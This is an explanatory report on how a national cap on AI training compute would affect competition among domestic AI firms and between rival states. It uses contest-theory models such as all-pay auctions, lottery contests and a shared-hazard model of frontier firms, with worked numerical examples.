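# Unilateral National Compute Caps in a Contest Among Firms and States

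## What is a national compute cap, and which contests does it affect?

A national compute cap is a state's legal limit on the computing power its AI developers may use for a training run or for research. Most proponents think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, and they want to slow it by restricting an input that governments can measure. The cap affects both the contest among companies inside the country, all of which it binds, and the contest between countries, where it binds only the country that adopts it. Economists can use contest theory, which studies rivalries where all competitors spend resources but only some win, to work out the cap's effect on each contest and on the two together.

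### Compute, training runs and frontier firms

"Compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs, next to data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that a few companies make, so a government can find them, count them and deny people access to them. Researchers measure compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, and the computer's speed in FLOP per second.

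A training run is the process in which a model learns from data, and it takes more compute than any other part of development. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model and only a few to run one copy of it, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Frontier firms are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Their largest training runs likely passed $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the international report.

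### Caps and reporting thresholds

Most of the FLOP figures that lawmakers have written so far trigger oversight rather than cap training. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP as carrying systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, made developers report models above $10^{26}$, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recounts. Neither rule limited the size of the models firms could train. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe such thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, after which regulators decide on other grounds what the developer must do.

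Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) distinguish two kinds of threshold in *How to Catch a GPU*. Activity above a "strict" threshold is prohibited, while activity above a "regulated" one needs a licence or monitoring. One proposal can contain both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets a cap by prohibiting training above $10^{24}$ FLOP. It also requires monitoring from $10^{22}$ FLOP, about what 16 Nvidia H100 chips can do in a week, but this lower threshold is not a cap.

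A cap's level matters as much as its type. In the four draft agreements for which Koopmanschap and Barten list figures, the strict limit on training ranges from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. The lowest limit is less than DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its V3 model ($3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2025, a tenth of the highest limit. A cap that high does not directly change anyone's behaviour until a firm wants to exceed it.

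Licensing is harder to classify because it works like a cap for firms that cannot get a permit but is closer to a reporting duty with a delay for firms that can. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new federal department issues safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Firms would then need permits for "advanced" AI, and the department's secretary could move the threshold as the technology changes, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The bill was still a proposal in November 2026.

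### What a cap can limit

The most familiar kind of cap limits the size of a single training run. In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre sketches one that would start in the United States. The executive branch would tell companies to stop any new run that might exceed $10^{27}$ FLOP. The order would cover firms that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there, so it would reach some foreign developers. Runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP would only need to be registered. Aguirre adds that Washington should press other countries to do the same and signal that it may lift the pause if they refuse.

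A fixed limit on run size loosens over time, because better algorithms get the same capability out of less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years at the slow rate, a run at an unchanged cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP would do what takes $9 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP today. At the fast rate, it would do what takes $3.6 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP today. A limit on single runs also leaves firms free to spend the rest of their compute on experiments, including those that find better algorithms.

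A state can instead limit the country's total supply of compute. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on product safety, workers and the environment. It covers sites that firms use to develop or run AI at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Existing centres would keep running, so the bill would freeze the national stock of compute without cutting it. Firms that had already built a lot would keep their advantage over those that had not. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, in an attempt to slow foreign developers along with American ones.

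Finally, a cap can limit the share of its compute that a firm may spend on making AI more capable. The best worked-out example comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

### Four options for the United States

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four policies that the US government could adopt without an agreement with other countries. "Pacing" here means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible. The group calls the proposals tentative and would start with the simplest, then move towards the ones that work better but are harder to run.

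The simplest national compute cap is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a firm uses only internally. One way to enforce it is to require firms to use all their compute for inference for outside customers. Any chip not serving a customer would have to sit idle, so the rule would cap compute for capability research at zero. Firms could still stockpile AI-generated training data for later, and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient.

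The next option allows some research. A firm would have to devote at least, say, 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, so the two floors together act as a ceiling. Publication is required because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and a firm that did capability work in the published share would fund research that benefits its competitors. Some would still happen. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that the published share advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which brings the effective ceiling closer to 10%. The group would begin with a safety floor of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement was producing safety results without much capability progress. Auditors inside the firms would check that the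 compute reported as serving outside customers really did so, and firms would agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others.

Instead of setting these floors, the government could restrict which models may help with AI research, such as by allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would replace a compute cap, so a firm could put every chip it owns into research, but its AI assistants would be out of date. The AI Futures Project expects the rule to allow faster progress than the floors while models are weaker and slower progress once they are strong, because an old model is a bigger handicap when new ones do most of the research.

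The group's preferred long-run policy, which is also a substitute, is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate how likely each firm's operations were to cause an irreversible catastrophe, and the firm would have to keep that probability below a limit such as 1% a month. The firm could choose how to do this, for example by slowing down, switching to less efficient but safer methods, or spending more on monitoring.

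One drawback of the risk ceiling, according to the AI Futures Project, is that it depends on judgement, so a hostile government could use it against a company it dislikes, whereas a compute-based slowdown would apply to all frontier companies equally. But common rules, meaning rules that bind every contestant at one level, can affect the race among firms differently. If every firm may use 5% of its compute, a firm with twice the chips still has twice the research compute, while a limit on FLOP per run pulls the larger firm down to the level of the smaller.

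### Effort, prizes and two kinds of contest

In economics, a contest is a situation in which rivals spend effort to win a prize and the losers do not get their effort back. For example, a firm that spends a billion dollars on a training run and comes second does not recover the money. In AI, the effort is mainly the compute that a contestant uses to advance capabilities, and the prize is whatever it gains from being ahead.

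In an all-pay auction the highest effort always wins, however small its lead. Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100, and one spends 30 while the other spends 29. The first gains 70 and the second loses 29. If the second had spent 31 instead, it would have gained 69 and the first would have lost 30.

In a lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. More effort therefore improves a contestant's chance but doesn't guarantee a win. If the two firms spend 30 and 10, their chances are 75% and 25%. If they spend 30 and 29, the first firm's chance is about 51%, and raising the second firm's spending to 31 would increase its chance by less than two percentage points.

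AI development has features of both an auction and a lottery. Sastry and colleagues observe that general performance improves predictably as developers apply more compute, which favours the auction picture. But they also stress that compute alone does not determine capabilities. The researchers who developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as others already had, which looks more like a lottery. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. His remark doesn't settle which picture fits better, because both kinds of contest have only one winner and differ in how likely the side with the most compute is to win.

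### One cap, two contests

A hypothetical example shows why a national cap is hard to judge. Two home firms, A and B, use 100 and 60 units of compute for capability research, and a foreign firm uses 50. The home state then limits each of its firms either to 40 units or to 40% of its previous use. In this example, no firm or state adjusts in any other way, though real ones would.

| | No cap | Limit of 40 units | Limit of 40% |
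|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of A, B and the foreign firm | 100, 60, 50 | 40, 40, 50 | 40, 24, 50 |
| Lottery: A's chance against B alone | 62.5% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Lottery among all three: chance that a home firm wins | 76% | 62% | 56% |
| Auction: winner between A and B | A | tie | A |
| Auction: winner among all three | A | foreign firm | foreign firm |

The cap applies to both firms A and B. An absolute limit levels the contest between them, while a percentage limit doesn't change their odds. Between the states, either version is a handicap because it limits only one of them. Its severity depends on the type of contest. In the lottery the home state remains the favourite, but in the auction it goes from certain victory to certain defeat.

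The contestants also want different prizes. A firm wants profit, and losing the market to a domestic competitor hurts its profit about as much as losing to a foreign one. A government that wants national leadership cares little whether A or B wins, but a great deal whether either beats the foreign firm. It also has reason to care about the safety of everyone in the country. If AI development carries a shared hazard, meaning a risk of catastrophe that harms every contestant whoever causes it, each firm bears only a small part of the harm its own haste might cause. So a government may want its firms to race less hard against each other but still stay ahead of the foreign firm. A cap helps with the first goal but works against the second.

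Much of the argument over caps depends on which contest people have in mind. Barnett warns that a state that slows its own development alone risks falling behind its rivals. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post proposing a US-Chinese limit on new data centres, argues that no individual firm can slow down alone without giving up its position either. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in early 2026 that they would support slowing down if other countries did too. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) cited their statements in favour of domestic action. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported that in July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI,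 but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

A national cap would address the firms' worry about domestic competitors because it would restrict them all at once, but it would not directly restrict the foreign rival. The AI Futures Project still favors a cap, partly because it thinks the United States has a large enough lead to give up some of it for safety, and partly because it thinks China might follow.

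## What does a cap do to competition among firms in one country?

A cap narrows the lead of a country's top AI firm over its domestic competitors. Its effect on the firms' total spending is less obvious, and the best-known result on caps in contest theory is that they may increase it.

### How a cap can raise total effort

Two economists, Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, studied limits on what lobbyists may spend to win a favour such as a government contract. They modelled lobbying as an all-pay auction between two bidders who value the prize differently, and they noted that the model also suits research and development contests. Suppose two AI firms compete for a market that is worth 10 to the stronger firm and 8 to the weaker one, perhaps because the stronger has more customers to sell to. (The numbers are an illustration of Che and Gale's formulas.)

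Without a cap, no pair of fixed budgets is stable. If the weaker firm always spent 5, the stronger would spend slightly more and win, and the weaker would then do better to spend nothing or to outbid it again. Each firm therefore has to make its spending unpredictable. In equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its plan, the stronger firm is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 8. The weaker firm spends nothing 20% of the time and otherwise chooses from the same range in the same way. The stronger firm wins 60% of the time, because it wins whenever its rival spends nothing and half of the remaining 80% of the time. It spends 4 on average and the weaker firm spends 3.2, for an average total of 7.2.

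The weaker firm holds back because its rival can always outbid it. The weaker firm would pay at most 8, and the stronger firm could pay 8 and still gain 2.

A cap of 3 removes that threat. If both firms spend 3, they tie, and each wins half the time. The weaker firm expects to gain 4 − 3 = 1 and the stronger 5 − 3 = 2. Neither may spend more, and either would lose for certain if it spent less, so both spend exactly 3 and total effort falls to 6. The same reasoning holds at a cap of 3.9, where the weaker firm still expects to gain 0.1, but total effort is then 7.8, which is more than the firms spent without a cap.

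| | No cap | Cap of 6 | Cap of 3.9 | Cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger firm's average effort | 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Weaker firm's average effort | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Total effort | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 6 |
| Stronger firm's chance of winning | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Average effort of whichever firm spends more | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3 |

A cap of 3.9 levels the odds and raises total effort because the weaker firm stops staying out of the contest. The stronger firm cuts its average effort by only 0.1, while the weaker raises its own by 0.7. A cap between 4 and 8 changes neither the odds nor the average totals, because the firms shift some of their effort up to the cap and some down to lower amounts, and the two shifts cancel out.

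In this example, only caps between 3.6 and 4 raise total spending, so a regulator would be fairly unlikely to choose one by chance. The range is wider when the firms are less equal. If the market were worth only 4 to the weaker firm, any cap between 1.4 and 2 would raise total spending. A cap can also draw in firms that would otherwise not compete. Without one, only the two firms that value the market most spend anything, so a third firm that valued it at 7.8 would stay out. Under a cap of 2.5, all three could profitably spend 2.5, for a total of 7.5.

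Che and Gale suggest that limits on research spending could in this way shorten the expected time to an innovation. That would follow if progress depended on firms' total spending. But if the speed of frontier AI depends mostly on the top spender, the last row of the table matters more, and there the cap of 3.9 cuts effort from 5.1 to 3.9. The result is therefore less worrying for a government that wants a slower frontier than for one that wants less money in politics. A government that wants a slower frontier might still worry about having two firms near it where there had often been one, since either could cause an accident.

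### Where the result fails

Che and Gale's result requires a contest in which a tiny lead decides the winner. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, showed that the result does not carry over to lottery contests. In a lottery, the same two firms would exert efforts of about 2.5 and 2, and the stronger would win 56% of the time. A cap of 2 lowers the stronger firm's effort to 2 and leaves the weaker firm's almost unchanged, so the odds become even and total effort falls from 4.4 to 4. The cap does not draw the weaker firm back into the contest, because it was already competing: in a lottery, even a small effort gives a firm some chance of winning.

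Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, similarly concluded that a cap cannot raise total effort in contests with many players where the highest effort does not guarantee a win. They add in an online appendix that levelling the field matters less when there are two or more strong contestants, because the strong ones already keep each other working hard. The American frontier, with several well-funded firms close together, looks more like that case than like a contest with one clear favourite.

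The effect can also disappear when firms don't know what the prize is worth to their rivals. Che and Gale assume that bidders know each other's valuations. In *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002) studied bidders who know only their own. They found that a cap does not raise average effort as long as each extra unit of effort costs no more than the one before. If each unit costs more than the last, a cap can raise average effort when there are enough bidders. This exception could matter for AI, because the cost of each extra unit of compute may well rise when chips and electricity are scarce.

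Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, found that in large contests with constant or falling unit costs, a cap always reduces total effort, even when contestants know each other's valuations. When only two unequal firms compete, the stronger one is confident and the weaker one hesitant, and a slightly lower cap can abruptly bring the weaker firm in. In a large contest, all firms face nearly the same competition, so a small change in the cap has a small effect. In the published version, *Bid caps in large contests* (2019), they also show that a strict cap always reduces contestants' total costs, even where rising unit costs allow total effort to increase.

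Frontier AI has too few firms for the large-contest result to be very reassuring. The results on noise seem more relevant, because product quality and luck in research also help decide which firm leads.

All of this assumes that firms cannot exceed the cap. Kaplan and Wettstein, in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, a 2006 comment with the same title as the original, pointed out that people often exceed spending limits and pay a penalty. After the 1999 Israeli election, for example, the winner's party was fined 3.2 million dollars. If both contestants can exceed a cap at the same extra cost, the stronger can still outbid the weaker, so the odds do not change. Each contestant also bears the same total cost as before, but part of it now goes on fines or less efficient substitutes, so average effort falls. A compute cap that firms can exceed in this way could still slow them, but it wouldn't make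 the contest more even or save them any money.

Che and Gale replied that a flexible cap can still level the contest if it burdens the stronger contestant more. In one of their examples, the stronger lobbyist is better at raising money, so a limit on money mainly hurts that side. This brings the two sides' chances of winning closer together and raises total cost. By the same logic, a compute cap should hurt a firm that leads because of its data centres more than one that leads because of its algorithms.

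A regulator has to choose a cap without knowing exactly what the prize is worth to each firm, which makes it hard to avoid the range of caps that increase spending. This may not matter much on average. According to *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, a lower cap can raise spending in a particular case, but it always reduces the total expected in advance.

### Unequal bidders in a laboratory

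Che and Gale predict that both sides will spend up to a strict cap, but real people may not calculate so carefully. Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022), in *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, tested the prediction on 240 people at the University of Bonn, mostly undergraduates. Pairs competed in an all-pay auction for a prize worth 180 units of play money to the strong player and 60 to the weak one. Participants played 40 rounds against randomly rematched opponents and switched roles halfway. Four of the rounds counted toward their actual pay.

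The experimenters ran five versions with different caps and tie-breaking rules. In the two that test Che and Gale's result most directly, tied bidders had equal chances of winning. One group could bid up to 200, which should constrain nobody, and the other could bid only up to 29, just under half the weaker player's valuation.

| | Cap of 200, predicted | Cap of 200, observed | Cap of 29, predicted | Cap of 29, observed |
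|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger player's average bid | 30 | 33.3 | 29 | 25.2 |
| Weaker player's average bid | 10 | 12.4 | 29 | 20.2 |
| Total | 40 | 45.7 | 58 | 45.4 |

Under the strict cap, weaker players raised their bids by more than 60%, and the reported payoffs imply that they won about 35% of the time rather than 22%. Stronger players lowered theirs by about the same amount, so the total hardly changed. Weaker players still bid exactly zero 22% of the time over all 40 rounds under the strict cap, although in theory they never should. The total was higher, at 52.8, under a milder cap of 53, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only six independent groups per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on spending, although the levelling effect was large enough to show up clearly.

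Llorente-Saguer and colleagues note that the paradox disappears even in theory if the stronger side always wins ties. Two AI firms at the same cap would be tied on compute, but customers would choose the better product, and the firm with better algorithms or a larger sales force would probably win more than half the time. The more reliably it wins, the less reason its competitor has to spend up to the cap.

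### Three firms and a shared hazard

Bidders in Che and Gale's model can only cost each other money, but AI firms may also endanger one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three equal firms in which a catastrophe at any one would ruin all three.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the firms during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses a share $x$ of its compute to spend on capability research for the whole period. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. Cutting research from 50% to 25% of compute lengthens the period only from 18 months to about 22, because compute doubles every six months whatever the firms do and extra research compute has diminishing returns.

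Using capable models and training stronger ones are both dangerous. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, and it builds up over time. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore lets firms reach each stage with more safety knowledge, but it also prolongs the danger at that stage.

The prize goes to one firm, and arriving early improves the odds without settling the matter. Each month of head start multiplies a firm's odds against a competitor by $e^{\kappa}$. Gan uses $\kappa = 0.075$, so a firm that is a year ahead of two level competitors wins 55% of the time instead of a third. With $N$ firms, firm $n$ tries to maximise

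$$U_n = e^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_m H(x_m)}\; e^{-rT(x_n)}\;(\Pi p_n + B).$$

The first factor is the probability that no firm causes a catastrophe, where $H$ is the hazard that builds up over the period. The second discounts the payoff at rate $r$ for each month before the firm's arrival date $T$. In the last factor, $\Pi$ is the prize, $p_n$ is the chance of winning it, and $B$ is what the firm is worth even if it loses.

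How much safety must a month of delay buy before a firm accepts it? Let $V$ be the amount by which one more month reduces $H$. A firm that slows down alone gets only $V/N$, because it controls only one of the $N$ frontiers. It gives up $r$ in discounting and $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ in expected winnings, where $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the firms have at stake. Setting the benefit equal to the cost and multiplying by $N$ gives the hurdle:

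$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

With three firms, $r$ = 0.25% a month and $\pi$ = 0.5, the hurdle for a racing firm is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, all firms slow down together, so the industry gets all of $V$ and no firm's odds of winning change. The hurdle is then $r$, or 0.25% a month. If a month of delay would cut the hazard by 1%, firms would want to take it under a common rule, but each would refuse it while racing.

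| | Research share of compute | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two firms racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five firms racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the second row would almost completely stop capability research for nearly six years. The AI Futures Project's compute floors are a more realistic comparison, since they would leave firms an effective 5% to 10% for capability work. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 40% under a common limit of 5% and 52% under a limit of 10%. His formula for arrival dates implies takeoff periods of about 33 and 28 months, respectively. These figures are calculated with safety research fixed at 5% of compute, but the AI Futures Project would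 eventually want a much larger share for safety.

These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of firms from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which chose them by judgement. He assumes the discount rate, the size of the prize and the 50% research share, then sets $\kappa$ to the value that makes firms choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to make firms race this hard, but not whether it is that strong. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the racing hurdle is about 7 times that of the common rule instead of 33 times. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no value of $\kappa$ makes firms choose a 50% share.

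The most important assumption is probably that safety knowledge grows with time. If it did not, a slower firm would only spend longer in danger, and firms in Gan's model would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule. If useful safety research requires the most advanced models, a cap would probably help less than these figures suggest.

### One firm's pledge and a rule for all

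A firm can slow down without waiting for a law. Gan calculates that if one of the three firms cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06% and the others respond freely, they reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute. Risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if the same limit bound everyone. If the firm slows to 5% instead, the others still use 44% of their compute for research, and risk falls to 65%, compared with 40% under a common limit of 5%.

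When one of three firms restrains itself alone, the other two slow down a little because each now has one serious competitor instead of two. Each already wins about half the time, so a further head start is worth slightly less. But they still run two of the three frontier projects, and the restrained firm has almost no chance of winning. It would gain by speeding up again, and so would every firm if all three had voluntarily promised to restrain themselves. A national cap removes that incentive, as long as the government can detect cheating. Firms also lose less under a national cap than a firm that slows down alone, because each keeps its one-in-three chance of winning.

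In this model, safety rules reduce risk less if they don't limit speed. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan tests a generous version of its effect by raising every firm's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute. The firms respond to the lower danger by racing harder, putting all of the remaining 75% into capability research, and risk falls only to 54%. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed lowers risk to 4%.

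Gan leaves out foreign rivals and assumes that the common rule binds every firm that could win the prize or cause the catastrophe. A national cap binds every such firm only if no foreign developer is close to the frontier. Otherwise, the 69 months would apply only to the home firms, and the 6% would exclude any danger from abroad.

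## What happens when only one of two rival states is capped?

A one-sided cap lowers the capped state's chance of winning and, unless it is very strict, makes the rival try harder. The size of both effects depends on whether a tiny lead in effort is enough to win. The simplest models treat each state as a single contestant, as if its government directed all of the country's research compute, and assume the rival knows about the cap when choosing its effort.

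### A one-sided cap in an all-pay auction

Suppose AI leadership is worth 10 to the home state and 8 to the foreign state, and the state that exerts more effort wins. Without a cap, the states behave like the two unequal firms in Che and Gale's model. The home state wins 60% of the time and spends 4 on average, so its expected payoff is 10 × 0.6 − 4 = 2. The foreign state spends 3.2 on average and has an expected payoff of zero.

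Now the home state caps its own effort at 5. The foreign state can win for certain by spending slightly more than 5, so it never has to go higher and can count on a gain of about 3. This is awkward mathematically because there is no smallest amount above 5. Levine, Mattozzi and Modica (2024), in *The tripartite auction folk theorem*, solve this by letting the bidder who could go higher win a tie at the other's limit.

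As in the contest without a cap, no pair of fixed budgets is stable, so each state must randomise its budget in a way that leaves the other unable to gain by changing its own strategy.

The home state's spending must leave the foreign state with an expected gain of 3 from every amount $x$ that the foreign state might spend. If $G(x)$ is the chance that the home state spends less than $x$, this means $8G(x) - x = 3$, so $G(x) = (3+x)/8$. The home state therefore spends nothing 3/8 of the time and otherwise picks an amount between 0 and 5 uniformly at random.

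The home state sometimes spends nothing and loses, so its expected payoff is zero, and it must also be zero for every other amount the state might spend. This requires $10F(x) - x = 0$, where $F(x)$ is the chance that the foreign state spends less than $x$. So $F(x) = x/10$, which is 50% at the cap of 5. The foreign state therefore spends less than 5 half of the time and exactly 5 the other half.

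The home state can win only when it spends something, which happens 5/8 of the time, and the foreign state spends less than 5, which happens half the time. Both happen in 5/8 × 1/2 = 31% of contests, and the home state wins half of those, or about 16% of the total. The foreign state spends 5 half the time and an average of 2.5 the rest of the time, so its average effort is 3.75. *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2025) derives the equilibrium for any two bidders with different limits and valuations, and the table applies its formulas to this example.

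| | No cap | Home cap just below 8 | Home cap of 5 | Home cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home state's chance of winning | 60% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Home state's average effort | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Foreign state's average effort | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.75 | 2.6 |
| Home state's expected payoff | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign state's expected payoff | 0 | about 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Average effort of whichever state spends more | 5.1 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

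A cap just below 8 cuts the home state's chance of winning from about 60% to about 40%, even though the home state never spent more than 8 without a cap. Without the cap, the foreign state stayed out 20% of the time because the home state could outbid the most it was willing to spend. With the cap, the foreign state can always outbid the home state, so instead of staying out, it spends the full amount of the cap 20% of the time. The home state's average effort doesn't change.

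Such a mild cap would also backfire if the aim were to slow the frontier, because the average effort of the top spender rises from 5.1 to 5.9. That average rises under any home cap between about 6.7 and 8. Stricter caps slow the frontier, but the foreign state increasingly leads it. The foreign state's effort stays above its original 3.2 until the cap drops below 4. Below that, it eases off because it can win with little effort.

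A cap of 3 on the home state alone leaves it a 6% chance of winning. If both states had that cap, each would win half the time, as in Che and Gale's equal-cap result.

### Reach, head starts and handicaps

*All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2009) gives a formula for the payoffs in this contest that doesn't require working out how anyone randomises. The formula covers many kinds of unequal contestants. Siegel defines a contestant's reach as the highest score it could choose without losing money if it were certain to win. When two contestants compete for one prize, the one with the longer reach has an expected payoff equal to what it would get by winning with a score equal to its rival's reach, and the rival's expected payoff is zero.

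Without a cap, the home state's reach is 10 and the foreign state's is 8, so the home state's expected payoff is 10 − 8 = 2. *All-Pay Contests with Constraints* (Pastine and Pastine, 2011) extends the formula to contestants with spending limits. A cap of 5 cuts the home state's reach to 5, which gives the foreign state an expected payoff of 8 − 5 = 3. If spending 5 guaranteed a win, the home state would still gain 10 − 5 = 5, but its expected payoff is zero because the foreign state can always spend more. Each further unit off the cap raises the foreign state's expected payoff by one and leaves the home state's at zero, though the home state's chance of winning keeps falling. A government that wants to lead for its own sake, whatever the cost, would look at its chance of winning rather than its expected payoff.

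These payoffs stay the same even if the loser gets some of its money back, which matters because chips are still useful to a state that has lost a race. Siegel found that expected payoffs do not depend on how much the loser pays, as long as it pays something. Levine and colleagues show that when one bidder is willing and able to bid more than the other, each bidder's expected payoff stays the same even if only the winner pays. In that case the foreign state would bid 5 and win every time. The main exception they identify is a cap that binds both bidders at the same level, as in Che and Gale, so conclusions about common caps are a poor guide to one-sided ones.

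The example assumes that the states start level, but the AI Futures Project's argument for a US cap relies on the American lead. A lead can be represented as a head start, which is a score that a contestant has before it makes any effort. Suppose the home state's existing models and data centres are worth 4 units of effort. With a cap of 5, it can still reach a score of 9, which is higher than the foreign state would ever go. It never needs to add more than 4 units, so its expected gain is 6 with or without the cap. If its head start is worth only 2, the same cap limits its score to 7, and its expected gain drops from 4 to zero. In this model, a cap therefore does not reduce the home state's expected gain as long as the head start and the cap together exceed the highest score the rival would aim for. That score is hard to know, and a small error in estimating it could lead the home state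 to adopt a cap that greatly reduces its expected gain.

Some restrictions make effort less productive without limiting it. *Favoritism in Asymmetric Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2009) uses "handicap" only for this case, where a contestant's effort is discounted by a fixed percentage. The AI Futures Project's rule that only older models may help with AI research would probably work more like a handicap than a cap. If it halved the value of the home state's effort, the home state's reach would again be 5, because a score of 5 would take effort worth 10, as much as winning is worth. The expected payoffs would be 0 for the home state and 3 for the foreign one, the same as under a cap of 5.

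With a percentage handicap instead of a cap, the home state would win 31% of the time rather than 16%, and the foreign state's average effort would fall to 2.5 rather than rise to 3.75. Under the cap, the home state would profit from winning with 5 units, so the foreign state has to spend 5 half the time to deter it from trying. The handicap creates no such opportunity, so the foreign state can spend less. The disadvantage is that the home state spends 3.1 on average instead of 1.6, so the handicap saves it less money.

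In Kirkegaard's model, where contestants know only their own valuations, a contestant who benefits from favouritism may work harder. The home state therefore could not count on the foreign state to ease off, even under a percentage handicap.

### A one-sided cap in a lottery contest

In a lottery contest, a small difference in effort makes only a small difference to the odds, so a mild cap cannot suddenly reverse them. Suppose leadership is worth 100 to both states, but a unit of effort costs the home state 1 and the foreign state 3, perhaps because the foreign state has worse access to chips. If the home state's effort is $x$ and the foreign state's is $y$, the foreign state's expected payoff is

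$$\frac{100y}{x+y} - 3y.$$

Another unit of foreign effort raises the first term by $100x/(x+y)^2$. The foreign state keeps adding effort until this gain equals its cost of 3. Solving for $y$ gives its best response to any level of home effort:

$$y = \sqrt{\frac{100x}{3}} - x.$$

The home state likewise adds effort until $100y/(x+y)^2 = 1$. Both conditions hold only if $x = 3y$, so home effort is 18.75 and foreign effort is 6.25. The home state wins 75% of the time.

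If the home state caps its effort at 12, the foreign state raises its own to $\sqrt{400} - 12 = 8$, and the home state's chance falls to 12/20 = 60%. The foreign increase of 1.75 replaces about a quarter of the 6.75 units the home state gave up.

| Home state's effort | Foreign state's best response | Total effort | Home state's chance of winning | Home state's expected payoff | Foreign state's expected payoff |
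|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.75 (no cap) | 6.25 | 25 | 75% | 56 | 6 |
| 12 | 8 | 20 | 60% | 48 | 16 |
| 8.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 50% | 42 | 25 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 12.9 | 39% | 34 | 38 |
| 2.1 | 6.25 | 8.3 | 25% | 23 | 56 |

As the home state cuts its effort, foreign effort rises to a peak of 8.3, where the two states are level, and then declines. But it falls below its starting level only if the home state cuts its own effort below 2.1, a reduction of almost 90%. The home state's restraint alone would therefore make the foreign state race less than it did at the start only if the home state nearly left the contest.

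A cap still has better effects in the lottery than in the auction. Tightening the home state's cap always reduces both total effort and the top spender's effort, and the home state's chance of winning falls slowly at first. That chance is $\sqrt{3x/100}$, where $x$ is the home state's effort, so halving its effort from 18.75 lowers its chance from 75% to about 53%.

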